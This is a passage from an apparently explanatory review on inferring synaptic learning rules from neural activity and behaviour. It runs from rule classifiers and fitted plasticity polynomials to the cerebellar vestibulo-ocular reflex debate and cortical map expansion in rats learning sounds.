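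Real recordings are noisy and cover only a few neurons. To imitate this, Nayebi and colleagues added random noise to measurements from one architecture and sampled as little as 0.003% of the values in each layer, roughly comparable to recording several hundred neurons in the visual cortex. They then tried to tell the two alignment rules apart. Activity was the most reliable measurement at every level of noise and sampling, whereas weights worked well only with very little noise. This is probably partly because each unit's activity combines many weights, often thousands, so a few hundred units reflect much more of the network than a few hundred weights do. The test also put weights at a disadvantage, because the noise had the same absolute size for both measurements. Its standard deviation was at least 0.5, and weights in such networks are usually well below 0.1. Weights might be more useful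 than this simulation suggests if a microscope could measure synapses with errors that were small compared with their strength.

The main obstacle to using the method on a brain is that the classifier needs training examples whose learning rule is known. It can output only the four rules in its training data, even if an animal learned by a different rule or by several at once.

### A single snapshot after learning

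Kunin and colleagues had already tried to use real neural data to choose between learning rules. They compared networks trained by different rules with recordings from adult monkeys passively viewing images. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that is important for recognising objects. According to Nayebi and colleagues, the neurons' time-averaged responses could not separate many classes of rule, even among networks with the same architecture.

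The two results are compatible. The monkeys had finished most of their visual learning long before the recording, so the data captured only the end state of learning. The missing trajectory matters, because averaging each statistic over the whole of training generally made the rules harder to identify in Nayebi and colleagues' networks. Kunin and colleagues also had to compare their networks with a brain that none of the networks matched closely, and the larger differences between any artificial network and a cortex could easily hide small differences between rules.

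In a small enough network, the end state does contain traces of the rule. Cao, Summerfield and Saxe (2020), in *Characterizing emergent representations in a space of candidate learning rules*, used linear networks with one hidden layer, like the licking network, to learn 15 properties of eight plants and animals. They added feedback from the output y to the hidden layer, which therefore has the activity W₁x + γW₂ᵀy. The number γ sets the strength of the feedback. If t is the target output, the weight changes are proportional to

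ΔW₁: W₂ᵀ(t − y)xᵀ

ΔW₂: (t − y)(W₁x)ᵀ + γ(ttᵀ − yyᵀ)W₂.

As γ approaches zero, the last term disappears and the rule becomes ordinary gradient descent. With γ = 1 it is contrastive Hebbian learning, which compares the network's activity when the output is free with its activity when a teacher holds the output at the target. With γ = −1 it resembles predictive coding, in which higher layers subtract the activity they can predict. A second parameter, η, changes the first layer's rule. A positive η adds a Hebbian term, and a negative η adds an anti-Hebbian term, which weakens connections between active units.

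Many of these rules brought the error to zero but led the networks to different places on the solution manifold, with different similarity matrices in the hidden layer. Negative feedback emphasised the broad distinction between plants and animals, and positive feedback emphasised fine distinctions, such as oak versus pine. With a strong Hebbian term, the hidden layer no longer reflected the hierarchy. But the size of the initial weights also affects the similarity matrix, so an experimenter who found no hierarchy in it could not conclude that learning had been Hebbian.

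The rules also differed in how learning progressed. Under gradient descent, the networks learned the broadest distinction first, then each finer one, with four separate drops in error. The rule resembling predictive coding learned all but the finest level at about the same time. Some rules also produced temporary mistakes like those of a child who thinks that worms have bones because most animals do. Children show all of these patterns, which ruled out strong Hebbian learning for this task. Gradient descent, contrastive Hebbian learning and moderate versions of the other rules remained possible, so Cao and colleagues could narrow the candidates to rules near gradient descent but not to a single rule. They also warn that Hebbian learning might produce the same stages if the inputs had a hierarchical structure, which theirs did not.

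### Fitting a rule to a recording

A classifier chooses from a list of candidate learning rules. Another approach is to write a general formula for the weight change and adjust its parameters until a simulated network reproduces the recordings. This can find a rule that nobody thought of in advance, but researchers must first specify the network in which the rule operates.

In *Inferring learning rules from distributions of firing rates in cortical neurons* (2015), Lim, McKee and colleagues inferred a learning rule from recordings in the inferior temporal cortex. Neurons there respond less on average to familiar images than to new ones, but they respond more to their preferred images when those are familiar. The researchers had no recordings of synapses, so they inferred the changes in synaptic strength from the change in the distribution of responses. Their assumptions included that a single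 neuron's responses to many images could stand in for many neurons' responses to one image, and that the plasticity was in the connections among neurons within the area. They also assumed that the weight change is a function of the activity before the synapse multiplied by a function of the activity after it. The rule they inferred weakens synapses onto neurons that fire slowly and strengthens those onto neurons that fire fast.

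The earlier rule was inferred from responses averaged over the time an image was visible. Lim (2019), in *Mechanisms underlying sharpening of visual response dynamics with familiarity*, examined their time course. The response to a familiar image falls quickly after about 150 milliseconds and rebounds at about 230. A network with the inferred rule reproduced the averages but not the rebound. To produce the rebound, the model also needed adaptation, a slow process by which a neuron's firing reduces its own later firing. With adaptation added, however, the original rule, under which weakening outweighs strengthening overall, made the average response oscillate out of step with the strongest responses. In the recordings, they rise and fall together. Lim therefore concluded that connections within the area must strengthen on balance, and that the lower average response comes from weaker connections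 into the area. Using the time course of the same responses thus changed both the inferred rule and part of the proposed site of plasticity. Nobody knows the true rule in these monkeys, so the newer model could also be wrong, but the earlier model's good fit to the averages was not enough to establish its rule.

Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, inferred learning rules from whole trajectories of activity and tested their method on known rules. They wrote the weight change as a sum of products of the activity before the synapse (x), the activity after it (y) and the current weight (w), each raised to the power of 0, 1 or 2. This gives 27 terms with unknown coefficients. In Oja's rule, Δw = xy − y²w, the coefficient is 1 for xy, −1 for y²w and 0 for the other terms. They gave a model network the same inputs as the network trained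 with the known rule, compared the activity of the two at every time step, and adjusted the coefficients by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The coefficients of xy and y²w approached 1 and −1 and the others approached 0, although the method did not use the trained network's weights. It remained accurate with recordings from half of the neurons, but failed to recover the coefficients when few neurons were recorded and the noise was high.

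Ramesh and colleagues also used activity generated by Oja's rule, but found quite different rules that reproduced it. The results disagree mostly because of the data. As the reviewers of Ramesh and colleagues pointed out, the method tried to match only the distribution of the output neuron's activity and ignored which input came with which output. Many combinations of inputs and weights can produce the same distribution of outputs. One reviewer added that a polynomial such as Oja's rule has only one set of coefficients, so enough of the right data should identify it. Another contrasted the result with the pyloric circuits, which differ between real animals, whereas the different rules in the simulations reflect only the experimenter's uncertainty about a single circuit.

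These objections weaken the claim that the rules are indistinguishable in principle, but not the practical warning, since many experiments record only outputs. Ramesh and colleagues also found that the inferred rule depended on which candidate rules the modeller allowed. When they let the rule use averages over all synapses, or the activity of every neuron, they obtained further rules that fitted the output equally well but differed from the earlier ones. The same method did recover Oja's rule when the set of candidates was restricted enough.

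One way to handle this ambiguity is to search for a family of rules. *Meta-learning families of plasticity rules in recurrent spiking networks using simulation-based inference* (Confavreux, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that starts with a wide range of candidates and filters them in stages. *Memory by a thousand rules* used this approach to find its thousands of rule sets. Each set contains four rules, one for each combination of excitatory and inhibitory neurons on the two sides of a synapse, so the rules can compensate for one another in many more ways than a single rule allows.

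### When behaviour is the only record

Behaviour is easier to record than neurons, and Mehta and colleagues also fitted rules to it. Their simulated animal accepted or rejected a stimulus on each trial and sometimes received a reward. From these choices alone, the method found the correct term of a reward-modulated rule, although it underestimated the coefficient. However, predicting behaviour well did not mean recovering the weights well, as their tests with different amounts of data show:

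| Number of trials | Deviance in choices explained | Fit to the true weights (R², where 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% | 0.79 |
| 240 | 62% | 0.78 |
| 480 | 77% | 0.72 |
| 1,920 | 80% | 0.64 |

The predictions of choices improved while the estimates of the weights got worse, which Mehta and colleagues think may be due to overfitting. Each figure is an average of only three simulations, so small differences mean little. The same mismatch appeared across learning rules. Of the five in their main comparison, the rule whose choices the fitted formula predicted best (84%) had the worst fit to the weights (0.41). This comparison is looser because some rules make choices inherently more predictable than others, but it shows that a wrong account of the synapses can still predict behaviour accurately.

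Mehta and colleagues call this "sloppiness" and give a simple example. If a neuron's activity x is always 0 or 1, then x and x² are equal, and no amount of such data can show which of them belongs in the rule. They expect unlimited data to make the fitted rule unique, but the activity would also have to be more varied.

They then applied the method to 18 fruit flies choosing between two odours. A rule in which synapses gradually weaken in proportion to their strength predicted the flies' choices significantly better than one without this decay, which suggests that the flies actively forget. A rule based on the difference between the reward and what the fly expected fitted most flies better than one based on the reward itself, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Both results assume that learning changes a single layer of connections and that every synapse in it follows the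 same rule. Detailed anatomical maps support the choice of layer in the fly, but few other animals have such maps.

*Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks* (Liu, Geadah and Pillow, 2025) made fewer assumptions about the form of the rule. It studied mice that learned to turn a wheel according to which side of a screen showed a stimulus. The model has two decision weights, one for the stimulus and one for a preference for one side, and a neural network learns how these weights change after each trial. In simulations, a version that used only the current trial recovered REINFORCE, the standard reward-modulated algorithm. That version failed when the true rule also depended on earlier trials, but a version with memory succeeded.

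The version with memory also predicted the choices of new mice best. Judging by its fitted rule, mice seem to learn more from a trial after a run of rewards, and the changes after an error seem to make their choices worse. Liu and colleagues call inferring a rule from choices an under-constrained problem. Repeated fits from different random starting points predicted the choices about equally well but gave somewhat different rules, although the main features remained. The method also needs data from many animals. When they mixed simulated animals with different rules, it returned a rule in between, so the fitted rule could be one that no individual follows. A decision weight also describes a mouse's preferences, not a synapse in its brain.

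### What a similarity matrix leaves out

Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, asked which summaries of a network are sufficient to predict how its performance will change. In very wide networks, the prediction requires similarity matrices, but they are generally not enough. It also requires the error and the *gradient similarity matrix*, which compares how strongly the output would respond to a change in each hidden unit's activity.

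For example, suppose again that a trainer wants the licking network to produce one lick for the tone in addition to the lever press, and that each network takes one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Learning in the readout changes the licks for the tone by the step size times the error times the tone's similarity to itself. Learning in the input weights adds the step size times the error times the sum of the squared readout weights for licking. A third hidden unit with no input and a readout weight of 3 for licking is always silent, so adding it to the starting network changes neither the output nor the similarity matrix.

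| | Starting network | Transformed network | Starting network with silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the tone to itself | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of squared readout weights for licking | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Licks for the tone before learning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licks for the tone after one step | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Licks for the light after one step | 2 | 2.1 | 2 |

The silent unit makes the network learn almost three times as fast. Its connection from the tone starts at zero, but the large readout weight gives that connection a large gradient. An experimenter could not predict the difference from even a perfect recording of the hidden layer.

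The same theory covers other learning rules. With feedback alignment, the products of the readout weights and the random backward weights replace the squared readout weights. In the starting network, the readout weights for licking are 2 and 0. If the backward weights were −1 and 0, the first step would change the licks for the tone by −0.1, which is in the wrong direction. So the two tables and the error predict learning only if the second table reflects the signals that the actual rule uses. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues note that theorists still need to work out how to estimate that table reliably from neural data.

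Because these tables are averages over many neurons, an experimenter can record different neurons each day, as long as the samples are large enough. This works because the theory treats neurons in a layer as interchangeable, whereas real neurons come in different types and often lie near others with similar responses. The averages also stay the same when the hidden layer rotates, so they cannot show which neurons changed.

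### Learning as a probe

If hidden differences affect learning, then learning can reveal them. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, worked this out for a simple recurrent network. Four vectors, each with one number per neuron, describe all of its weights. The vector m carries the input to the neurons, z turns their activity into the output, and the connection from neuron j to neuron i is proportional to uᵢvⱼ. In the linear version, the activity at any moment is a mixture of m and u:

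h(t) = κₘ(t)m + κᵤ(t)u.

The two coefficients and the output depend on only four numbers, the overlaps of z with m, z with u, v with m, and v with u. (An overlap is the average product of two vectors' entries.) Ger and Barak call these four overlaps "loss-visible". Six other numbers are "loss-invisible": the overlaps of m with u and of z with v, and the squared lengths of the four vectors. They don't affect the output, but gradient descent depends on them. For example, the longer z and m are, the faster an error changes their overlap. The silent unit's readout weight has the same effect. All ten numbers predict the whole course of learning.

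Ger and Barak built two networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks produced identical outputs, even when the input was noisy. Both networks then learned to smooth a random signal. One network's error fell steadily, while the other's plateaued before falling further.

They also describe the activity of the two networks as identical before learning. The coefficients κₘ and κᵤ were identical, but the activity of every neuron cannot have been, because the networks differed in the length of u and in its overlap with m, and both affect the size of h. A complete recording could therefore have distinguished these two networks without any learning. Even a complete recording would not have distinguished them if they had differed only in the lengths of v and z and the overlap between v and z.

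Using learning to probe a network requires some knowledge of the learning rule. A jump from 0 to 1.4 licks in the licking network could come from a silent unit with a large readout weight, but the starting network without that unit would make the same jump with a step size of 0.28. An experimenter can use learning curves to infer hidden connections if the rule is known, or the rule if the connections are known, but cannot establish both from a single curve. One advantage of brain-computer interfaces is that the experimenter sets the readout, so that part of the network is known.

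Whether the invisible numbers can also store a record of earlier training depends on the learning rule. Ger and Barak trained a linear network on one task, then on a second, and then on the first again. Under plain gradient descent, all ten numbers returned to their earlier values, so the second task left no trace. This happened because of a conservation law of the kind that prevents gradient flow from turning the starting network into the transformed one. Under this law, the invisible overlaps must return once the visible ones do. Adam and random errors in the training targets both break the law. With random errors, the invisible numbers drifted while the visible ones remained mostly unchanged.

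Nonlinear networks store a trace of earlier learning more readily. When neurons' responses level off at high input, the size of the activity affects the output, so three of the six invisible numbers become visible and the conservation law no longer holds. Ger and Barak simulated ten pairs of initially identical networks. One twin in each pair learned to remember the direction of the latest input pulse, the other learned to add up its inputs, and both then learned to imitate the same third network. After they added a little noise to the ten numbers, a classifier could still identify which task each twin had learned first from the invisible numbers, but it did no better than chance with the visible ones. The simulations used the equations for the ten numbers instead of full networks, and these equations assume that the weights keep a bell-shaped distribution throughout training. The three numbers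 that remain invisible involve only v and z, so an experimenter would have to measure synapses to find such a trace in a brain, because recordings of activity would not show it.

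## Eye-movement learning in the cerebellum

When the head turns to the right, the *vestibulo-ocular reflex* (VOR) turns the eyes to the left at about the same speed, so the image on the retina stays still. The reflex works in complete darkness because its input comes from the balance organs of the inner ear. The VOR circuit behaves more like a linear network than most brain circuits do, and researchers have recorded from it in great detail. Yet they have disagreed for decades about which of its synapses change during learning, and even about whether certain synapses become stronger or weaker.

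The reflex's *gain* is the speed of the eyes divided by the speed of the head, and training can change it. Suppose an experimenter turns a monkey to the right while the scene in front of it moves to the left at the same speed. The eyes have to move twice as fast as usual to hold the image still. After enough of this training, the eyes also move faster when the head turns in the dark. If the scene moves with the head instead, the gain falls.

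### Two explanations for a fall in activity

Signals about head movement reach the eye muscles by a direct route through the brainstem and an indirect route through the cerebellum. In the cerebellum, thin axons called parallel fibres carry the signals to *Purkinje cells*, the only output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. Purkinje cells inhibit brainstem neurons on the direct route, so the eyes turn faster when Purkinje cells fire less.

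After training has raised the gain, Purkinje cells on the right side fire less than before when the head turns right in the dark. The Marr-Albus-Ito account, developed from 1969 onwards, attributes this fall to weaker synapses. When the image slips across the retina, a second kind of input, the climbing fibres, carries an error signal to the Purkinje cells. This signal weakens the parallel-fibre synapses that were recently active. Physiologists call a lasting decrease in synaptic strength *depression* and a lasting increase *potentiation*.

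Miles and Lisberger pointed out in 1981 that Purkinje cells also receive an *efference copy*, a copy of the command that moves the eyes, so a change in their firing could come from the changed eye movement. To remove this influence, experimenters used VOR cancellation, in which the monkey looks at a target that moves with its head. The eyes then hardly move in their sockets, so the efference copy should be close to zero. In this test, Purkinje cells fired more after training, although the same head turn in the dark made them fire less.

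Miles and Lisberger concluded that the head signals to Purkinje cells had become stronger. In their account, the direct route through the brainstem also strengthens, the eyes turn left faster, and the efference copy of this faster movement lowers Purkinje activity in the dark. *Cerebellar Motor Learning* recounts that the early results from primates suggested the classical theory was wrong.

### The same activity from opposite changes

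A small calculation, with invented numbers, illustrates how both accounts can fit the same recording. Let H be head velocity, E eye velocity and P the Purkinje cell's firing relative to its resting rate, with movement to the right counted as positive. During a steady turn in the dark,

P = aH + fE,

where a is the net strength of the head input to the Purkinje cell and f is the strength of the efference copy. The head turns at H = 1. Before learning, E = −1 and P = 0. Afterwards, E = −1.4 and P = −0.2.

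If f = 0, a must have fallen by 0.2, from 0 to −0.2. If f = 1, a must have risen by 0.2, from 1 to 1.2, because the efference copy alone lowers P by 0.4. In general, the inferred change in a is 0.4f − 0.2. At f = 0.5, the Purkinje cell's firing falls even though its head input has not changed.

A second equation, E = −bH + P, includes the direct route, whose strength is b, in units where one unit of Purkinje activity changes eye velocity by one. The strength b rises from 1 to 1.2 for any value of f. During cancellation, E is zero, so P must equal b, and visual input supplies the part of P that the head input does not.

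| Before → after learning | No feedback (f = 0) | Intermediate feedback (f = 0.5) | Strong feedback (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head input to Purkinje cell, a | 0 → −0.2 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 1 → 1.2 |
| Head input to brainstem, b | 1 → 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 |
| Purkinje activity in the dark | 0 → −0.2 | 0 → −0.2 | 0 → −0.2 |
| Purkinje activity during cancellation | 1 → 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 | 1 → 1.2 |
| Visual input during cancellation | 1 → 1.4 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0 → 0 |

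So the cancellation test, which seemed to prove that the head input had strengthened, gives the same result in all three columns. Researchers often explain a change in a neuron's activity by plasticity somewhere upstream. In a loop, however, the brainstem is both upstream and downstream of the Purkinje cell.

### Eleven models of the same monkeys

Payne, Raymond and Goldman (2024), in *Interactions between circuit architecture and plasticity in a closed-loop cerebellar system*, tested whether this ambiguity remains with a large set of real data. They replaced each constant in equations like these with a linear filter, a curve that describes how a brief pulse in one signal affects another over the following milliseconds. Separate filters carried head velocity to the brainstem, Purkinje activity to the brainstem, and head velocity, efference copy and visual signals to the Purkinje cells. The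 visual signals included *retinal slip*, the movement of the image across the retina, and a prediction of where a regularly moving target would go next.

The recordings before learning came from two rhesus monkeys in 25 conditions. The monkeys turned in the dark, followed a moving target with their heads still, or turned while the target moved in the same or opposite direction. Most of these setups included back-and-forth movements at four frequencies, from 0.5 to 10 cycles per second, and single movements of four durations, from 80 to 500 milliseconds.

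Payne and colleagues built eleven models. In each, they fixed the total gain of the efference-copy loop at a different value, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and fitted the other filters to the data. The loop amplifies itself because extra Purkinje activity reduces the leftward eye movement, which makes the efference copy less negative and so raises Purkinje activity further. A gain above 1 would make the circuit unstable.

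All eleven models fitted the Purkinje activity and eye movements about equally well. The two filters into the brainstem were nearly identical across models, but the filters into the Purkinje cells differed greatly. The head input to Purkinje cells was small and slightly negative without feedback, but large and positive with strong feedback, where the efference copy cancelled it in the dark.

This happens because the experimenters could control only the movement of the head and the movement of the target. Since the circuit is linear, its responses to a head turn in the dark and to visual tracking with the head still predict its response to every combination of the two. At a given frequency, those two conditions give two equations for the Purkinje cell but three unknown inputs: head, visual and efference copy. Eye velocity doesn't provide a third equation because the circuit determines it from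 the other two signals. If one assumes a stronger efference copy, a stronger head input and a weaker visual input can compensate exactly. The brainstem has only two unknown inputs in the model, so the same two conditions determine both. Unlike the ambiguity in the feedforward licking network, this one remains even when the experimenter records every signal in the equations.

To model the effects of learning, Payne and colleagues used older measurements of the VOR at 0.5 to 50 cycles per second and of Purkinje activity at low frequencies only. They allowed only the head inputs to the brainstem and to the Purkinje cells to change. Every model reproduced the learned behaviour, and every model needed a stronger head input to the brainstem. But the head input to the Purkinje cells weakened in the model without feedback and strengthened in the model with the strongest feedback, with the switch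 at a feedback gain of about 0.4. When they blocked the inferred direction of plasticity in a model, it could no longer reproduce the change in Purkinje activity.

These results depend on the assumption that learning does not change the efference-copy synapses. Payne and colleagues expect those synapses to strengthen when the gain of the reflex increases, if they follow the same rule as the others. In the numerical example, a must fall by 0.12 if f stays at 0.2, but it must rise by 0.02 if f increases from 0.2 to 0.3 during learning. So even an accurate measurement of feedback strength before learning might not be enough to infer the direction of plasticity.

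### Vision and the cancellation test

The cancellation test eliminated most of the efference copy, but it could not eliminate visual feedback, because the monkey needs vision to keep its eyes on the target. After training, the stronger brainstem pathway pushes the eyes harder to the left, so the visual pathways must raise Purkinje activity further to hold the eyes still. In the model without feedback, this extra visual input outweighed the weakened head input.

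Payne and colleagues had fitted the learned change in Purkinje activity only in the dark, so its rise during cancellation was a prediction. The prediction was not very demanding, because they also adjusted the visual prediction signal to keep the eyes as steady as before learning, which requires more Purkinje activity when the brainstem pathway is stronger. However, the rise also appeared in separate simulations without the prediction signal, where cancellation became slightly worse after learning and the extra retinal slip increased the visual input to Purkinje cells.

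When the researchers prevented the brainstem pathway from changing, the rise disappeared in both the model without feedback and the model with strong feedback. One of the paper's reviewers therefore thought its results agreed strikingly well with Miles and Lisberger, who mainly proposed plasticity in the brainstem. Payne and colleagues accepted that the brainstem must change to explain these data but maintained that the direction of change in the cerebellum was central to the debate. The earlier paper *Synaptic Plasticity in Medial Vestibular Nucleus Neurons* already described a consensus that learning changes at least one site in the cerebellar cortex and another in the brainstem's vestibular nuclei.

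### How strong is the feedback?

Stimulating the Purkinje cells directly, with the head still and the room dark, provides the missing third equation. In an older experiment on monkeys, Lisberger applied five electrical pulses at 200 per second and found that the resulting eye movement died away quickly. Strong feedback would prolong the movement, whose duration is roughly proportional to 1/(1 − g), where g is the loop gain. The movement lasts about 1.7 times as long as it would without feedback at a gain of 0.4, 2.5 times as long at a gain of 0.6, and never decays at a gain of 1.

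The brief response is strong evidence against a gain of 1, which the original Miles-Lisberger account requires. A circuit with that gain would also be on the edge of instability, so any change in the head input to the Purkinje cells would need an exactly matching change in the brainstem. But the stimulation data do not determine the direction of plasticity. They came from a single monkey, and Payne and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that the data were consistent with gains up to about 0.6. In the models, gains between 0.4 and 0.6 still imply potentiation.

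Their main argument for weaker feedback is that only models with weak or no feedback agree with the many experiments in which climbing fibres depress parallel-fibre synapses. That is reasonable, but it uses evidence about the synapses to choose the feedback strength, so it can't independently show that the synapses weaken.

Voges, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanisms underlying vestibulo‐cerebellar motor learning in mice depend on movement direction*, found that Purkinje cells in mice fired more ordinary spikes when VOR gain increased. This need not contradict a model with net depression. As Payne and colleagues explain in discussing a related proposal, both sides of the cerebellum control the eyes, and more firing on the left during a rightward turn has the same effect as less firing on the right. Interventions are also hard to interpret, because a greater capacity for depression evidently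 doesn't mean more learning. *Systemic pharmacological suppression of neural activity reverses learning impairment* reports that mice with enhanced depression at parallel-fibre synapses were selectively impaired at eye-movement learning.

Anatomical evidence can't establish the strength of the loop either. An efference copy may come from brainstem neurons that receive no input from the Purkinje cells it reaches, in which case there is no loop. Newer recordings have made the copy itself clearer. In *Neural circuit mechanisms to transform cerebellar population dynamics for motor control*, Herzfeld and Lisberger (2025) recorded identified cell types in the same part of the monkey cerebellum during visual tracking, including 86 mossy fibres, which bring signals into the cerebellar cortex, and 101 Purkinje cells. The mossy fibres kept firing while the eyes held still at the end of a movement,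 whereas Purkinje activity mostly followed eye velocity and returned close to its resting level. Payne and colleagues' models considerably simplify what enters the cerebellum, because their efference copy is a nearly instantaneous eye-velocity signal.

Payne and colleagues propose stimulating Purkinje cells with and without their parallel-fibre input. If feedback through those fibres is strong, blocking it should shorten the eye movement. Wada, Funabiki and Nakanishi ran a similar experiment in mice in 2014, blocking the granule cells that give rise to parallel fibres. The block appeared to have little effect on the time course of the movement, which suggests weak feedback, but they did not quantify the effect. If researchers can identify the neurons that carry the efference copy, they could also remove that input directly.

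Another proposal is to repeat the cancellation test immediately after training, before the brainstem has changed. The models with weak feedback predict no rise in Purkinje activity then. But the strong-feedback model also showed no rise when brainstem plasticity was prevented, so the test would mainly show when the brainstem changes. It could still provide evidence against a loop gain of exactly 1, which would require the head inputs to the Purkinje cells and to the brainstem to change together from the start.

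### Both accounts at different times

Most of the measurements after learning came from monkeys that had trained for several days, long enough for a memory to move from the cerebellar cortex to the brainstem, a process called *systems consolidation*. In *Principles of operation of a cerebellar learning circuit*, Herzfeld, Hall and colleagues (2020) found behavioural evidence for this sequence in monkeys learning to track targets. Learning began quickly in the cerebellar cortex, which retained it poorly, then moved to a deeper nucleus that retained it well.

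Bhasin, Raymond and Goldman (2024), in *Synaptic weight dynamics underlying memory consolidation*, simulated how synapses change during this transfer. They trained a model circuit for half an hour, then ran it for 23.5 hours without information about errors. During training, the net head input to the Purkinje cells fell. Afterwards, the altered Purkinje activity slowly strengthened the brainstem pathway, until that activity returned to its baseline and the brainstem stopped changing.

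Without an efference-copy loop, the head input to the Purkinje cells returned to its starting value. With a loop, it had to rise above that value, because the eyes now moved faster and the larger efference copy would otherwise have kept Purkinje activity below baseline. The earlier numerical example shows the same reversal when f is fixed at 0.2, the eyes turn at −1.4 throughout the period after training, and the brainstem gradually takes over.

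| | Before training | Just after training | Partly consolidated | Fully consolidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head input to brainstem, b | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Purkinje activity in the dark | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Head input to Purkinje cell, a | 0.2 | −0.12 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

Comparing the first two columns would lead an experimenter to agree with Marr, Albus and Ito about the direction of plasticity in the cerebellum, while comparing the first and last would lead them to agree with Miles and Lisberger. This happens with weak feedback, and behaviour is the same in the three later columns. Bhasin and colleagues offer this as one possible resolution of the controversy, but so far it has been shown only in simulations.

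Researchers have measured synapses directly in a related reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. *Distinct cerebellar engrams in short-term and long-term motor learning* (2014) reports that short-term learning reduced the number of receptors at synapses between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells. After five days of training, the number of receptors per synapse was unchanged, but 45% of the synapses had disappeared. This looks like lasting depression, whereas the simulations showed a reversal. But *a* in the example is a net strength, the difference between excitation through parallel fibres and inhibition through neighbouring interneurons. In one version of Bhasin and colleagues' model, the excitatory input stayed weaker after consolidation, but the inhibitory input weakened even more, so the net input rose. Testing that version would require measuring the inhibitory synapses as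 well.

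## Sound learning in rodents: expanded cortical maps and strengthened synapses

In the cerebellum, researchers mostly had to infer changes in synapses from the firing of neurons. Some experiments on sound learning in rats and mice are more direct. Researchers have measured the strength of a single set of synapses as an animal learned, and they have also changed that strength themselves and observed the animal's behavior.

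Martin, Grimwood and Morris (2000), in *Synaptic plasticity and memory*, set out criteria for judging whether such changes store a memory. The hypothesis they evaluated is that synaptic plasticity is "both necessary and sufficient for the information storage" that a memory requires. They proposed four tests:

- *Detectability*: if an animal remembers something, synapses somewhere in its nervous system should have changed.
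- *Mimicry*: if an experimenter produces the same pattern of changes artificially, the animal should behave as if it remembered something that never happened.
- *Anterograde alteration*: if an experimenter prevents the changes during an experience, the animal should remember it less well.
- *Retrograde alteration*: if an experimenter alters the changes afterwards, the memory should change too.

Mimicry tests sufficiency, and the two kinds of alteration test necessity. Even if a set of synapses passes all four tests, the results do not identify the learning rule.

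### Maps that grow and shrink

Each neuron in the primary auditory cortex responds best to a certain frequency, and the neurons are arranged in a map from low to high tones. Training an animal on a tone often enlarges the area tuned to it. The 2011 review *Cortical encoding of pitch* cites areas up to nine times as large as in control animals, although at least one study found no change in the maps of trained cats. The map summarises activity, so it can't show which synapses changed.

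Reed, Kilgard and colleagues (2011) tested whether enlarging the area of cortex that responds to particular tones helps an animal learn. They enlarged it without training, using the method from Kilgard and Merzenich's *Cortical map reorganization enabled by nucleus basalis activity* (1998). They repeatedly played low tones to rats while electrically stimulating the nucleus basalis, a group of cells deep in the forebrain that releases acetylcholine across much of the cortex. The rats then learned to tell similar low tones apart. According to Scientific American's *The Learning Brain Gets Bigger--Then Smaller*, rats with an enlarged low-frequency area learned this within three days, whereas control rats took more than a week.

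Within 35 days the enlarged area had returned to its original size, but the rats kept their skill. In rats that learned through weeks of ordinary training, the area also expanded and then shrank back while the skill remained. An experimenter who mapped the cortex only at the end would have found nothing unusual, even though the rats had learned.

So a rat doesn't need the enlarged area to perform the task. It is less certain whether the enlargement itself made the rats learn faster, because acetylcholine reaches many areas at once and could have changed other synapses. When researchers enlarged parts of the map by stimulating the auditory cortex directly, the rats' frequency discrimination did not change. *Cortical encoding of pitch* therefore concludes that a larger area alone is not enough for this kind of perceptual learning. *Response Variance in Functional Maps* (2013) adds that map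 changes sometimes accompany worse perception. But the order of the map may matter for fine distinctions. In *Auditory map reorganization and pitch discrimination in adult rats* (2012), long exposure to quiet noise disrupted the map, and the rats became worse at telling similar pitches apart but could still distinguish very different ones.

*Remodeling sensory cortical maps implants specific behavioral memory* (2013) describes the map experiment that came closest to mimicry. Rats heard a 3.66-kHz tone together with nucleus basalis stimulation. They later behaved as if they remembered a specific tone, but it was not consistently the one they had heard. The cortical area for 3.66 kHz typically shrank, but in each rat the area that expanded matched the tone that its behaviour singled out.

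That match holds rat by rat, so it is better evidence for a link between map and memory than a difference between group averages would be. It also counts against the most obvious learning rule, that acetylcholine strengthens whichever synapses are active at the time. Under that rule, the expansion should have been at 3.66 kHz.

### Expansion as a search

Kilgard compares the expanded map to a search committee. The expansion provides many candidate circuits for solving the new task. Once a few work, learning preserves them and the others revert. This explains why a larger area could speed up learning and why it could later shrink without any loss of skill.

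The lasting changes would then involve too few neurons and synapses to affect the map, which makes Kilgard's account hard to test with maps alone. The account predicts that the map will return to normal, but this would also happen if the skill had come to depend on a different part of the brain.

The account also suggests that an animal should have difficulty learning if its cortical map cannot expand. *Frequency Specific Optogenetic Stimulation of the Locus Coeruleus Induces Task-Relevant Plasticity* (2024) cites experiments in which blocking the reorganisation of a cortical map stopped animals from learning a new task. But a treatment that blocks reorganisation may also block other plasticity, and some rats learn without map expansion.

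The evidence for this comes from a task in which rats press a bar for water while a tone is on. If they press during silence, a light flashes and they have to wait longer for the next tone. Some rats stop pressing when the tone stops, while others keep pressing until the light flashes. Both strategies work, but only rats that rely on the light develop a larger cortical area for the tone.

Elias, Bieszczad and Weinberger (2015), in *Learning strategy refinement reverses early sensory cortical map expansion but not behavior*, asked whether strategy could also explain why the area shrinks again. They trained rats to press for a 5-kHz tone but not for a lower or a higher one. The researchers rewarded one press in the first seven seconds after the tone to encourage the rats to keep pressing until the light flashed. The rats' performance stabilized in six or seven sessions on average, after which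 the researchers divided the training as follows.

| | No further training | One more week, then two weeks of rest | Three more weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rats | 11 | 6 | 10 |
| Trials in which the rat pressed until the light flashed, last session | About 60–70% | 35% | 15% |
| Trials in which the rat stopped before the light flashed, last session | About 10% | 29% | 77% |
| Area tuned to the 5-kHz tone | Enlarged | Enlarged | Same as in untrained rats |

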